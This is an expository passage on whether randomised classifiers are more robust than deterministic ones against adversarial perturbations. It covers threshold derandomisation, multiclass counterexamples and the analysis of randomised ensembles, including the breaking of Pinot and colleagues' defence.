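With two labels, a deterministic classifier can always match the mixture if it can come from a larger class. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues start with a randomised classifier that outputs 1 with probability h(x) on input x. For each threshold α between 0 and 1, they define a deterministic classifier that outputs 1 when h(x) is above α.

1. Drawing α uniformly between 0 and 1 and using that threshold gives the answer 1 with probability h(x), so it reproduces the randomised classifier.
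2. If the true label is 0, the attacker's best change is the one that makes h as large as possible. This change is the best one against every threshold at once. If the label is 1, the same is true of the change that makes h as small as possible. (If there is no largest or smallest value, a limit replaces it.)
3. The attacker therefore gains nothing from knowing the threshold, and the randomised classifier's risk is at least the average risk of the threshold classifiers.
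4. At least one threshold has a risk no higher than that average.

For a mixture of three equally likely classifiers, the threshold rules predict 1 when at least one, at least two, or all three classifiers output 1. One of these rules is at least as robust as the mixture, but it isn't always the majority vote, and finding it requires knowing the population. Using the rule also means running all three classifiers, while the mixture runs only one.

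Randomising therefore doesn't help if the class already contains these combined rules. Classifiers with a straight boundary don't form such a class, because a rule that answers 1 whenever either of two such classifiers does can have a bent boundary. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) proves that an optimal deterministic classifier exists for two labels. The proof is harder than it would be without an attacker, because the risk at an input depends on the classifier's answers at all nearby inputs.

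These theorems concern an attacker who faces no penalty, so they don't directly contradict the claim by Pinot and colleagues. But that claim is false for such an attacker when there are two labels and any classifier is allowed.

### Three or more labels

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows that with more than two labels, randomising can help even if every classifier is allowed. Suppose five equally likely inputs, each with its own label, form a ring in which the attacker can turn any two neighbours into the same altered input. A deterministic classifier can protect at most one of any two neighbours, so it is right on at most two of the five inputs and its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier that flips a fair coin between the two labels at each shared input has a risk of 1/2.

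Yao's inequality shows that no classifier does better. Here each case is a plan of attack, and in the hard distribution the attacker moves each input towards a random neighbour. Each of the five shared inputs then receives probability 1/10 from each of two labels. A deterministic classifier gives only one answer at each shared input, so it loses at least 1/10 there and at least 1/2 in total.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose there are K inputs with different labels, and the attacker can make any two of them indistinguishable but never three. A deterministic classifier can then be right on only one input, while a randomised classifier can be right half the time on each. With ten inputs the risks are 0.9 and 0.5, and as K grows the gap approaches 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that checking whether a population has a gap of at least a given size is co-NP-complete, so there is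 probably no fast way to do it in general.

### Randomised ensembles in practice

Two groups broke the defence by Pinot and colleagues in 2022 with stronger attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, who were one of the groups, then worked out when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Let r₁ and r₂ be the classifiers' risks, and let s be the probability of an input on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change. If s is larger than the difference between r₁ and r₂, the best mixture is a fair coin flip, with a risk of

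(r₁ + r₂ − s)/2.

Otherwise it is best to use the better classifier alone. For example, with risks of 0.5 and 0.6, the coin flip lowers the risk to 0.45 when s = 0.2 but doesn't help when s = 0.05. The formula holds because the mixture's loss on each input changes linearly with the coin's probability, except at one half, where the attacker switches from fooling one classifier to fooling the other.

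The broken defence used weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which can never be the only best choice. Dbouk and Shanbhag also point out that an attacker can fool the defence's second classifier on every input. Since s can't exceed r₁, a mixture with such a classifier can't have a risk below 1/2 unless the first classifier's risk is already below 1/2. The defence's reported accuracy of 55% means a risk of 0.45. If the first classifier was about as good as ordinary adversarial training, which has a risk of 0.58, that result was impossible, and the original attacks must have been too weak.

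*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, in which Dbouk and Shanbhag presented their attack, relates it to earlier work on randomised defences. Attackers usually find a harmful change by calculating which direction raises the classifier's error fastest, and randomness can hide this direction without removing the weakness. Several earlier defences looked strong for that reason until researchers designed attacks specifically for them. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 experiments, however, a new training method made randomised ensembles about as robust as a deterministic ensemble that runs all its members, with a fraction of the computation.

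*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) derandomises robust classifiers by drawing and storing several sets of random numbers in advance, then taking a majority vote over the resulting deterministic classifiers. Suppose the randomised classifier's risk under attack is 0.05. By Markov's inequality, the attacker can raise its chance of error to 0.4 or more on at most 12.5% of inputs. On the rest, with enough draws, the vote is almost certainly right for every change the attacker could make. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible changes. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the stored numbers, but the bound on the risk rises from 5% to slightly more than 12.5%.

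They tested a variant on CIFAR-10, using a network that normally draws new random first-layer filters for each image. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and took a majority vote. Under PGD, an attack that alters the image in many small steps, the vote was right on 63.0% of images, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original network. Under AutoAttack, a set of attacks that is normally stronger, the figures were 67.0% and 65.9%.

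These gains are small, and some of them may come from training 11 networks instead of one. Both methods also did better against AutoAttack than against PGD, which suggests that AutoAttack missed changes that would have fooled them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fixing the randomness makes a classifier more robust, though it suggests that fixing it does little harm.
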